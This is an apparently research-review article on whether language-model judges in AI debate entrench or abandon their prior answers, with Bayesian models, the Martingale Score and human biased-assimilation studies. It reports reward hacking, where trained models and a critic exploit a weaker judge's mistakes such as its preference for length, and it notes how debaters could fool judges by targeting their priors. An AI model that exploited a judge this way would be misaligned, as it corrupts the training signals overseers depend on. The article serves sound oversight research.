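# Do language-model judges bend debate arguments towards their prior answers?

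## Debate, judges and prior answers

Debate is a method for supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a third AI system, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to train systems that know more than they do. In later work the judge is often a language model, usually weaker than the debaters.

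A language-model judge will usually pick an answer if asked before the debate, and this prior answer may affect how it evaluates the arguments. It may give too much credit to arguments for its own side, or it may drop its answer as soon as someone objects. Either habit would be harmful, because developers use the verdicts of such judges to train other models.

### Why AI systems judge AI systems

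Developers train language models partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a scorer grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate samples of the model's output, and a second model learns to predict their ratings and supplies the grades. This method is slow, and it works only while the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they proposed that a model trained on human verdicts should judge most debates. They assumed that judging a debate takes less skill than taking part in one.

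In a newer practice, a language model assigns the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think this could become the dominant way to train models on tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research. They also think it is natural for developers to use the previous generation of model to judge the next, in which case the judge would, by design, be weaker than the model it judges.

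The danger is reward hacking, in which the model under training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues observed this on mathematics problems, where they had an answer key but did not use it in training. One model wrote solutions and a weaker, fixed judge graded them. The grades kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time.

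Training tends to find whatever a judge consistently gets wrong, which would include any lean towards the judge's own prior answer.

### How a debate runs

In the original game, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Each statement attacks the one before it, so neither debater lists every merit of both places.

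*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the debaters had read a short story and the human judge had not. The judge first wrote down a probability for each of two answers. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the debaters took turns. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quoted from the story. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and chose whether to stop or continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under this rule, a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

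Other researchers vary the format. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to propose a solution in one role and criticise it in the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one, and the two argued simultaneously for three rounds of at most 100 words each. In all of these formats, the judge takes no part in the argument. AI researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and then vote. Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish the two uses.

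Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and doubled its length limits so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, where one capable system talks to a judge who cannot check its claims. A difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy could arise because the judge hears both sides or because the sides answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separate these effects with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. They attribute any further gain in accuracy from debate to rebuttal.

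### Why truth should have the advantage

The case for debate rests on one claim from Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their clearest example is about counting primes. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. Bob asks her to split it into separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those counts must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half's count in the same way, and so on. About thirty halvings reduce a range of a billion numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. The judge can therefore catch the lie even though it could never have counted the primes itself.

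The mathematical version treats the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one debater can give it a proof to check, it can decide those in NP. Each further turn of argument and counter-argument raises this by one level, and with polynomially many turns and optimal play, the judge can decide anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve it.

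They also ran a small test in which a classifier had to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them and the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit beforehand. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, similarly describes debaters who zoom in on individual flaws until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

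Whether a judge's prior answer matters depends on the last step of the debate. The prime-counting judge checks one number, so its earlier guess about the total makes no difference. A debate about history or medicine usually ends in a statement that the judge must assess for plausibility, and its prior answer can affect that assessment. Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves, as belief bias in human judges. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A single debate follows a single line of argument, so Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

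### What a prior answer can do to a verdict

In the extreme case, a judge always keeps its first answer. If those answers are right 70% of the time, its verdicts are right 70% of the time, and the debates have added nothing. Worse, the judge rewards the same wrong answers every time they come up, so the debaters learn to say what the judge already thinks. Taking a majority vote over several judges, one of the remedies Irving and colleagues suggest for belief bias, helps only if the judges do not share the mistake.

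Real judges would presumably be less stubborn than that. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a warehouse fire began in the wiring or in stored batteries. Before the debate, it puts 70% on the wiring, but the batteries were to blame. Alice argues for the wiring and opens with an electrician's warning from the year before. Bob argues for the batteries and opens with the alarm log, which shows that the battery-bay sensor tripped first, eleven minutes before the power failed. Alice replies that this sensor had given two false alarms that month. Bob produces a receipt showing that a technician replaced the sensor a week before the fire, and Alice has no answer.

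The judge might update its view: give the warning some weight and the log more, see that the receipt refutes Alice's objection, assign the wiring a probability of 25%, and decide for the batteries. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the judge's probability should change.

The judge might instead become more confident in its prior answer. It treats the electrician's warning as close to proof, but raises the possibility that the technician fitted the new sensor badly, without applying similar doubt to the warning. It ends with 85% on the wiring, although nothing in the exchange justified a rise. In people, psychologists call this uneven weighing of evidence biased assimilation.

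Or it might give in, switching to the battery theory as soon as Bob disagrees and sticking with it. It would switch even if Bob produced no log or receipt and only insisted that the wiring theory was wrong.

The judge that updates and the judge that capitulates give the same verdict here, so a researcher who counts right answers would score them equally. To tell them apart, the researcher has to give Bob a bad case and see whether the judge still yields. A judge that keeps its answer is right to do so if Bob argues badly. It is entrenched only when it moves further towards its prior answer than the arguments warrant. Irving and colleagues proposed a related check, which is to ask for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If every new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the method is not working.

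### The before-and-after table

Recording each judge's answer before and after the debate and sorting the pairs into four cells shows more than final accuracy alone. The counts below are invented, for two hypothetical judges who each hear the same 200 debates.

| Answer before → after | Slow judge | Restless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 118 | 75 |
| Right → wrong | 2 | 45 |
| Wrong → right | 22 | 65 |
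| Wrong → wrong | 58 | 15 |
| Total right before | 120 | 120 |
| Total right after | 140 | 140 |

Both judges' accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. The slow judge changes its answer 24 times and is almost always right to do so, but it leaves most of its initial errors uncorrected, and these make up 58 of its 60 final mistakes. The restless judge changes its answer 110 times. It corrects most of its initial errors but makes 45 new ones, so three quarters of its final mistakes arise during the debates. Someone who wanted to fool the slow judge would find out what it already believes, while someone who wanted to fool the restless judge could start by contradicting it.

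The table shows where the judges' mistakes are, and so what to test next, but not why a judge changed or kept its answer. The slow judge may have left 58 errors uncorrected because it was entrenched or because the honest debaters argued poorly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for all four cells for human judges of claims about COVID-19. It calls a change from right to wrong a harmful update and the reverse a beneficial one. Carro and colleagues report both kinds of change for people and for models. Such percentages depend on the denominator. For example, the restless judge's 45 harmful updates are 22.5% of all its debates but 37.5% of the debates in which it started out right.

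To fill the cells, the same judge must answer the same question before and after the debate. A separate group of judges who answer without any debate gives a useful average starting accuracy, but cannot show which judges changed their answers. The questions must also be ones on which judges already hold a view. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judges knew nothing of the story, and in 91% of debates their starting confidence was between 45% and 55%, so they had hardly any prior answer to defend.

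### What "belief" means for a language model

A person's prior answer can safely be called a belief, but the word needs more care with a language model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out the philosophical objection in *Are language models rational?*. A belief is defective if it is false, but basic training on text only pushes a model to predict how text continues, so an internal state that represents a falsehood is not defective if it helps the prediction. They reply that later training which rewards truthful answers can give the model's internal states truth as an aim, and so make them beliefs.

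Studies of judges can leave that question open, because they use "belief" for things they can record. The simplest is the expressed answer, which is the option the model picks. Researchers often also ask for a stated confidence, which Carro and colleagues collect on a scale from 0 to 100. With access to a model's internal numbers, they can also record the probability it assigns to each possible answer, for instance to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Hofweber and colleagues base their account of a model's strength of belief on such probabilities, though they warn against simply equating the two. The choice of measure affects what counts as a change. If a judge's confidence in a wrong answer drops from 90 to 55, its stated confidence has changed a lot, but the four-cell table shows no change because the judge still picks the wrong answer.

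Stated confidence is convenient but may not be trustworthy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that bets and payments for accuracy, the usual ways of getting honest probabilities from people, don't work with language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that the probabilities models report can violate basic axioms of probability.

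The most direct test so far is more encouraging, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single inferred number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. This number predicted the most capable models' answers well, and a single probability stated by the model predicted them over 90% as well. The stated probability was a much poorer guide for weak models, which is a difficulty for research on debate, where the judge is usually the weaker model.

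Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, giving a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. A model's prior answer can therefore differ from one run to the next, even without a debate. Some of the change in a before-and-after table may be this run-to-run variation, and researchers can estimate how much by asking the judge the same question twice without a debate.

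Many models also make poor test cases because they start out right on most of the questions. To get enough judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a false general belief into the instructions of some of them. This makes the starting point easy to control, but they also told those judges to revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues concede that a judge that then keeps or abandons its answer may be following instructions rather than revising a belief.

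## What an unbiased judge would do with a debate

To tell whether a judge is entrenched, a researcher needs a standard for how far the arguments should have moved it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A judge that gives answer A a 70% chance has odds of 7 to 3. In the form used by Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the rule for an answer A and evidence E is:

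$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

In a debate, E is everything the debaters said. The left-hand side is the judge's odds after the debate, and the last fraction is its odds before. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable E would be if A were true, divided by how probable E would be if A were false.

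Suppose the judge at 70% hears arguments that are twice as likely if A is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the judge's odds on A fall from 7/3 to 7/6, which is a probability of about 54%. The judge has moved sixteen points in the right direction and still answers A. A table of verdicts before and after the debate would show no change, so an unchanged verdict does not prove entrenchment. Judges with strong priors will rarely switch even if they update perfectly. To switch, this judge would need arguments more than 7/3 times as likely if A is false, and a judge that started at 90% would need arguments more than nine times as likely.

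Debaters argue for their own side whatever the truth is, so the mere fact that Bob makes a case for the batteries in the warehouse fire is no evidence. An unbiased judge would consider whether he could have made this particular case if the wiring had been to blame. Bob's alarm log is evidence because a log like it would be hard to get if the batteries hadn't started the fire. Alice's silence about the receipt counts too, because she would probably have used a good reply if she had one. The judge that went from 70% to 25% on the wiring was treating the whole exchange as seven times as likely if the batteries were at fault. A judge that capitulates goes wrong by giving too much weight to bare assertions, which anyone can make whatever the truth is and which therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the judge's answer.

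A judge that ignores its prior and goes by the arguments alone is also biased, because it commits base-rate neglect. Liang illustrates this with a test for a condition that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 95% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 19, yet someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having the condition.

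### Biased assimilation as unequal weights

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A judge's log-odds are zero at 50%, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours the alternative. Each argument adds or subtracts an amount that reflects its strength. With natural logarithms, one unit of support for A means evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely if A is true as it is if the alternative is true.

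In a simple model of biased assimilation, the judge multiplies the strength of each argument by one weight if the argument supports the judge's prior answer and by another if it opposes that answer. An unbiased judge uses a weight of 1 for both. The table shows what happens in a balanced debate, with one unit of argument on each side.

| Judge | Weight on agreeable arguments | Weight on disagreeable arguments | Starts at 70%, ends at | Starts at 30%, ends at |
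|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Biased assimilation | 1.2 | 0.6 | 81% | 19% |
| Sluggish | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70% | 30% |
| Over-yielding | 0.6 | 1.2 | 56% | 44% |

Suppose two judges start at 70% and 30% on the same answer, and each multiplies the log-odds of arguments for its prior answer by 1.2 and of arguments against it by 0.6. After they read one argument from each side, each worth one unit of log-odds, the gap between them grows from 40 points to 62. Longer debates widen the gap further, and after three such exchanges the judge that began at 70% is at 93%. The bias also means the honest side needs stronger arguments to overturn a wrong prior answer. If one unit of log-odds supports the prior answer, an unbiased judge at 70% switches once the opposing case has a likelihood ratio of about 6, while the biased judge switches only at about 30.

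The sluggish judge is faulty but not entrenched, because it underreacts to everything. In the earlier example, its confidence would have fallen only to 61% instead of 54%.

A judge can also become overconfident in its prior answer while weighing the arguments fairly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, model confirmation bias as giving too much weight to the prior itself. A judge that weighs both sides correctly but multiplies its prior log-odds by 1.7 also goes from 70% to 81% in the balanced debate. A single debate like this can't distinguish overweighting the prior from discounting arguments against the prior answer, but a longer one might. Extra rounds of balanced argument leave the judge at 81% if it overweights its prior only once, at the start, but each round pushes it further if it discounts arguments against its prior answer.

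### Using the prior once

A Bayesian judge can properly trust evidence less when it contradicts the judge's prior. Suppose the judge of the warehouse fire is 70% confident that the wiring caused it, then hears a night guard blame the batteries. The judge thinks there is an even chance that the guard saw the fire start and is reporting it truthfully. Otherwise the guard is guessing, and is equally likely to name either cause. Overall, the guard would blame the batteries 75% of the time if they caused the fire, and 25% of the time if the wiring did. The likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the batteries, so the judge's confidence in the wiring should fall from 70% to 44%.

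The judge should also trust the guard less than before. It expected the guard to blame the wiring, so the surprising answer is some reason to suspect a guess. The probability that the guard saw anything falls from 50% to about 38%, whereas blaming the wiring would have raised it to about 58%. An unbiased judge will therefore trust a witness who agrees with it more than one who disagrees. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this biased evaluation and report a general consensus that it can be rational. Even Lord, Ross and Lepper, whose 1979 experiment is the classic demonstration of biased assimilation, thought it reasonable to be sceptical of reports of miracle cures.

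The error is to use those ratings to weigh the same testimony. If the judge recalculates the likelihood ratio of the guard's statement with 38% in place of 50%, it gets 2.2 instead of 3, so it ends at 51% and still blames the wiring. It has used its prior twice, once to mark down the guard and again to reach the verdict. If two guards contradict each other, an unbiased judge stays at 70%, but one that double-counts in this way rises to 80%. In effect, it gives testimony that agrees with its prior a weight of about 1.2 and testimony that disagrees about 0.7, so double counting is one possible cause of the model's unequal weights.

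This makes ratings of argument quality hard to interpret. A judge that gives lower ratings to arguments against its prior answer may be correctly following Bayes' rule. The test for bias is whether those arguments still move its verdict as much as they should.

### The Martingale Score

Researchers can seldom calculate the correct verdict to compare with a judge's, because nobody can say exactly how likely a real argument would be if its conclusion were false. They can instead test whether the judge's expected change of belief is zero, as Bayes' rule implies, which doesn't require them to assess the arguments.

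The guard shows why. Before the guard speaks, the judge can work out what it will think afterwards. It expects to hear "wiring" with probability 60%, which would take it to 87.5%, and "batteries" with probability 40%, which would take it to 43.75%. The weighted average of these is 70%, exactly where it started. The same is true of any evidence. After hearing x, the judge's probability for A is P(A and x) divided by P(x). To find the average over everything it might hear, multiply each of these by P(x), which cancels the denominator, and add them up:

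$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(A\text{ and }x)}{P(x)}=\sum_x P(A\text{ and }x)=P(A)$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Liang explains informally that someone who expects more information to change their mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a measure of entrenchment on this. For each of many questions, they take the probability b that a model assigns to one of two answers beforehand, and the change Δb by the end of its reasoning. They then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of that line:

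$$M=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta b_i-\overline{\Delta b})(b_i-\overline{b})}{\sum_i(b_i-\overline{b})^2}$$

A bar denotes an average over all questions. The numerator measures whether starting belief and change rise and fall together, and the denominator measures how much starting beliefs vary. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, change is uncorrelated with starting belief, and M tends to zero as the number of questions grows. A score of +0.1 means a judge who starts at 80% on an answer moves, on average, six points further towards it than one who starts at 20%. With equal numbers of judges at 70% and 30%, the biased judges in the table above would score about +0.55, and the over-yielding ones about −0.69.

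The main advantage of M is that researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answer. They can therefore use it for debates about politics or the merits of an academic paper, where nobody can settle who was right.

But a judge can score zero without being Bayesian. If a judge raised its probability for "yes" by ten points after every debate, whatever it started with, the line would be flat and M would be zero, even though the judge's beliefs would shift predictably. The slope is also nearly useless when starting beliefs hardly vary, as in Michael and colleagues' reading experiment.

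### When a fair judge fails and a biased one passes

The derivation averages over what the judge expects to hear. A researcher's average over what judges actually heard will match it only if the judge's expectations are accurate. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) points out that people can fail any test of this type either because they don't follow Bayes' rule or because they follow it with mistaken beliefs about how their evidence arises.

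The problem is easiest to see with debates that settle the question completely, so that the judge ends at 100% on the right answer. Suppose a judge says 60% for its preferred answer but is right 80% of the time, and it prefers answer A half the time and B the other half. When it starts at 60% on A, it ends at 100% in four cases out of five and at 0% in the fifth. That averages 80%, so the average change is +20 points. When it starts at 40% on A, the average change is −20 points. The starting beliefs are 20 points apart and the changes are 40 points apart, so the slope is +2. This judge was underconfident at the start but accepted every decisive argument, including those that proved it wrong, yet such a large slope would appear to indicate severe entrenchment.

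Overconfidence has the opposite effect. An overconfident judge might assign 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. If it accepts every decisive argument, its probability falls by an average of 20 points when it starts at 90% and rises by an average of 20 points when it starts at 10%. The slope is −0.5, so the judge seems too ready to give up its answers.

A Martingale Score of zero can hide real bias. Suppose the same overconfident judge goes to 100% whenever the debate proves it right, but falls only to 67% when the debate proves it wrong. Its final confidence is 100% in 70% of cases and 67% in the other 30%. That averages 90%, its starting confidence, so its Martingale Score is zero. Yet it keeps all its wrong answers despite conclusive proof, so the debates don't improve its accuracy.

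He and colleagues describe the martingale property as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, citing Molavi. Molavi accepts that the property holds for a person's own expectations, but the paper's main theorem concerns what an outside observer can conclude. Unless the observer knows what the person expected to see, practically any pattern of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule, provided that nobody comes to believe something they had ruled out entirely. In Molavi's example, people start at 50% on a hypothesis, and new information takes a quarter of them to 80% and the rest to 100%. Everyone becomes more confident, which seems to violate the property. But they may have thought there was a 44% chance of receiving a signal that would disprove the hypothesis, in which case they were right to become more confident when it didn't arrive. A debate judge could easily be in this position.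 If it expects a competent opponent to refute a false claim, and the opponents it meets are mediocre, it will take their failure to refute a claim as support for that claim.

He and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration is a practical worry with language models. They therefore use a separate model as an independent observer, which reads the reasoning and gives a probability after each step, instead of asking the model under test how confident it is. This makes the scores consistent, but the slope then depends on the observer's calibration and may partly describe how the observer updates. He and colleagues checked that other models and two human raters gave probabilities that correlated strongly with the observer's, but correlation can't rule out this problem. If one rater's probabilities are all twice as far from 50% as another's, the two correlate perfectly, but one of them may be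 calibrated and the other not.

With an answer key, the researcher can group the questions by the judge's stated confidence, find how often the judge was right in each group, and use that rate as the starting belief instead. In the first example, the judge's 60% becomes 80%, and the slope falls from +2 to zero. Without an answer key, a positive Martingale Score is evidence that either the judge's confidence or its updating is wrong, but the researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

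### Random error in the prior

Suppose a judge's real belief is 60% both before and after a debate. If random error makes its recorded starting belief 70%, the researcher records a high start and a ten-point fall. If the error makes it 50%, the researcher records a low start and a ten-point rise, although the real belief did not change in either case. Random error always pulls the Martingale Score downwards because the same error is added to the starting belief and subtracted from the change. Augenblick and Rabin find the same effect in their test of rational updating, where it resembles a tendency to drift back towards 50%.

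For an error that is independent of the real belief, the size of the effect is easy to work out. If β is the slope that perfect measurement would give, the researcher will find on average:

$$M=\frac{\beta\,\sigma_b^2-\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the real starting beliefs and $\sigma_e$ that of the error. If real beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error one of 10, an unbiased judge will score −0.2. A judge with a true slope of +0.25, which is considerable entrenchment, will score zero.

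Errors of this size are plausible for language models, given the run-to-run variation that Smolin and Wilder found. A simple precaution is to ask for the starting belief twice, in separate runs, and use one answer as the starting point and the other to calculate the change. If the errors are independent, they no longer produce a spurious negative slope, though they still shrink the true slope, from +0.25 to +0.2 in this example. Augenblick and Rabin caution against treating all such variation as noise. They suggest that random swings in a person's real opinion should count against them in the test.

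### How rational judges can move apart

In the unequal-weights model, two judges with opposite priors both become more confident in their original answers after the same debate. Jern and colleagues show that this pattern, called belief polarisation, doesn't prove irrationality, though psychologists have often taken it as proof.

Two rational people can assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. For example, suppose Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger.

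The chess example relies on a simple factual disagreement, so Jern and colleagues impose a stricter condition. The two people must agree on how all the relevant facts bear on one another, and may differ only in how probable they think those facts are. If they disagree only about the hypothesis, they can't move in opposite directions, because they must agree on whether the evidence supports it. Polarisation requires a third factor that affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis.

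In their main example, the hypothesis is that the death penalty deters crime, and the third factor is what most experts believe. When the experts are right, a study reaches the correct conclusion 90% of the time. When they are wrong, their bias makes each study a coin toss. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80% confident that most experts disagree with her. Bob is only 20% confident that it deters crime and 80% confident that most experts believe it does. Both then read two studies with opposite findings. Such findings are much more likely if the studies are coin tosses than if each is 90% reliable, so they suggest that the experts are wrong. Because Alice and Bob each think the experts probably disagree with them, under Bayes' rule Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

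When Jern and colleagues filled in networks of this kind with random probabilities, the two simulated people polarised in roughly 5% to 12% of trials, so such cases are not especially rare. They also gave 417 people a diagnosis problem with two conflicting test results. In one version, the right response was to become more confident in the initial diagnosis. When the experimenters first pointed out that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% of participants did so. In a control version where confidence should have stayed the same, 22% became more confident. Without that reminder, the most common response to the first version was to become less confident, so people followed the Bayesian analysis only loosely.

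This defence applies to a debate judge if its verdict depends on background beliefs about which sources to trust or what evidence to expect. That may well be the case in Carro and colleagues' experiment, since a false general belief about a topic can affect both how plausible a particular claim seems and how credible the arguments about it seem. A judge with such a belief might rationally discount a sound argument. The defence is much weaker when the judge can check the decisive step for itself, as in the debate about counting primes.

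It also covers only individual debates. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions, which he goes on to reject, predictable polarisation is irrational whatever people's background beliefs are. He says this applies to Jern and colleagues' account, among others. For example, Alice's confidence rises to 88% if the two studies conflict and to 96% if both support her, but falls to 54% if both oppose her. She gives these outcomes probabilities of about 40%, 30% and 30%. The average is still 80%, so she can't expect in advance to end up more confident.

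She would do so predictably only if someone always showed her conflicting studies without telling her they were doing so. Debates always present conflicting arguments, because someone argues for each side. A judge that understands the format should expect this and draw no conclusion from the fact that there are two opposing cases. If it instead treats the conflict as a sign that the usual authorities are unreliable, it may grow more confident in debate after debate. It would be applying Bayes' rule correctly but would be wrong about where the arguments come from.

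Jern and colleagues also identify a pattern that no background belief can justify. In their example, a gambler grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. An experimenter can test a debate judge for the same fault by keeping the question fixed and varying which side has the better case. A judge that starts at 70% for A may be justified in raising that figure after one of those debates, but not after every debate it could be shown.

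## Experiments with human judges

Psychologists studied biased assimilation in people long before language models judged debates. Their experiments indicate how much of it to expect from human judges, the natural comparison for model judges.

### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which finding came first and which method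 each was paired with.

For each study, the students first read a card with only the result and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their views. They then read a fuller account with the method, the data, some criticisms and replies to them. After that they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained these ratings in writing, and rated the change in their views again.

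| Average rating (−8 to 8) | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study for deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study for deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Change in support, result only: study for | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Change in support, result only: study against | −0.7 | −0.9 |
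| Change in support, full account: study for | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Change in support, full account: study against | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups thought the study on their own side was better and more convincing. Supporters reported ending up 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points more against it, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence.

The last four rows are the most relevant to debate. When the students had seen only a result, both groups reported shifting their views in the direction it supported. They reported moving apart only after reading the details, criticisms and replies. A debate consists largely of criticisms and replies, so it gives judges plenty of reasons to dismiss arguments they dislike.

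The quality ratings alone don't prove bias, because a Bayesian can reasonably trust a study less when its result is surprising. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues, as Jern and colleagues did, that even the polarisation is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. There is also some doubt about whether the students' opinions polarised at all.

### Did opinions really move apart?

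Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring their views before and after. These methods can give different results, because a student who has just explained in writing what is wrong with a study may feel more certain but still give the same answer to the original question.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial biased assimilation. They also found polarisation in people's own reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), no replication that compared measured attitudes before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that real polarisation does happen after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They also pointed out that in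 some apparent cases, people with no opinion formed a moderate one, rather than moving from a moderate opinion to an extreme one.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had people read arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against the points they disliked, accepted the others uncritically, and ended up with stronger attitudes. This was especially true of those who started with the strongest views.

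Guess and Coppock mainly object that the 1979 experiment had no control group. Every student read mixed evidence, so nobody knows what they would have reported after reading something else. Guess and Coppock first repeated the original experiment with 118 people online and got much the same results, including the self-reported polarisation. They then analysed all 682 supporters and opponents in their experiment, whom they had randomly assigned to read different pairs of studies. Some read two studies for deterrence, some read two against, some read one of each, and others read pairs that included inconclusive studies.

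People who read one study for each side believed in deterrence slightly more than people who read two inconclusive ones, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents on a seven-point scale. If mixed evidence polarised people, it would have strengthened supporters' belief and weakened opponents'. Only the opponents' difference was statistically significant, and it was an increase. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both groups.

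Guess and Coppock ran two similar experiments, one on gun control with 2,122 people and one on the minimum wage with about 1,170. Across all three experiments, they made 24 estimates of how one-sided information affected people with a given starting view, and 23 were in the direction of the information. Wood and Porter (2018) tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired.

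A judge can be biased without showing backlash, which means moving away from the evidence. A judge that gives a weight of 1.2 to arguments it agrees with and 0.6 to those it disagrees with moves the right way after every argument, but too far after the first kind and not far enough after the second. Its bias would show up only when it reads both sides. The mixed condition in the capital punishment experiment is therefore better evidence against biased weighting than the 23 correct signs.

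The minimum wage experiment is less reassuring, because people who watched one pair of opposing videos ended up with more widely spread opinions than people who watched neutral ones. Guess and Coppock note that this could happen without backlash if everyone moved in the right direction but by different amounts. They also accept that average effects can hide a minority who do show backlash, and that people might resist more in a heated argument with an opponent. A debate judge only reads or listens to the argument, so it is more like their participants than like someone arguing with an opponent.

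### Rating arguments and being moved by them

More recent work confirms that people rate arguments partly by whether they agree with them. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked people how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then to rate an argument for or against each one. The good arguments gave strong evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but agreement had a larger effect than quality, roughly three times as large in the first experiment according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025). In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, which made no apparent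 difference.

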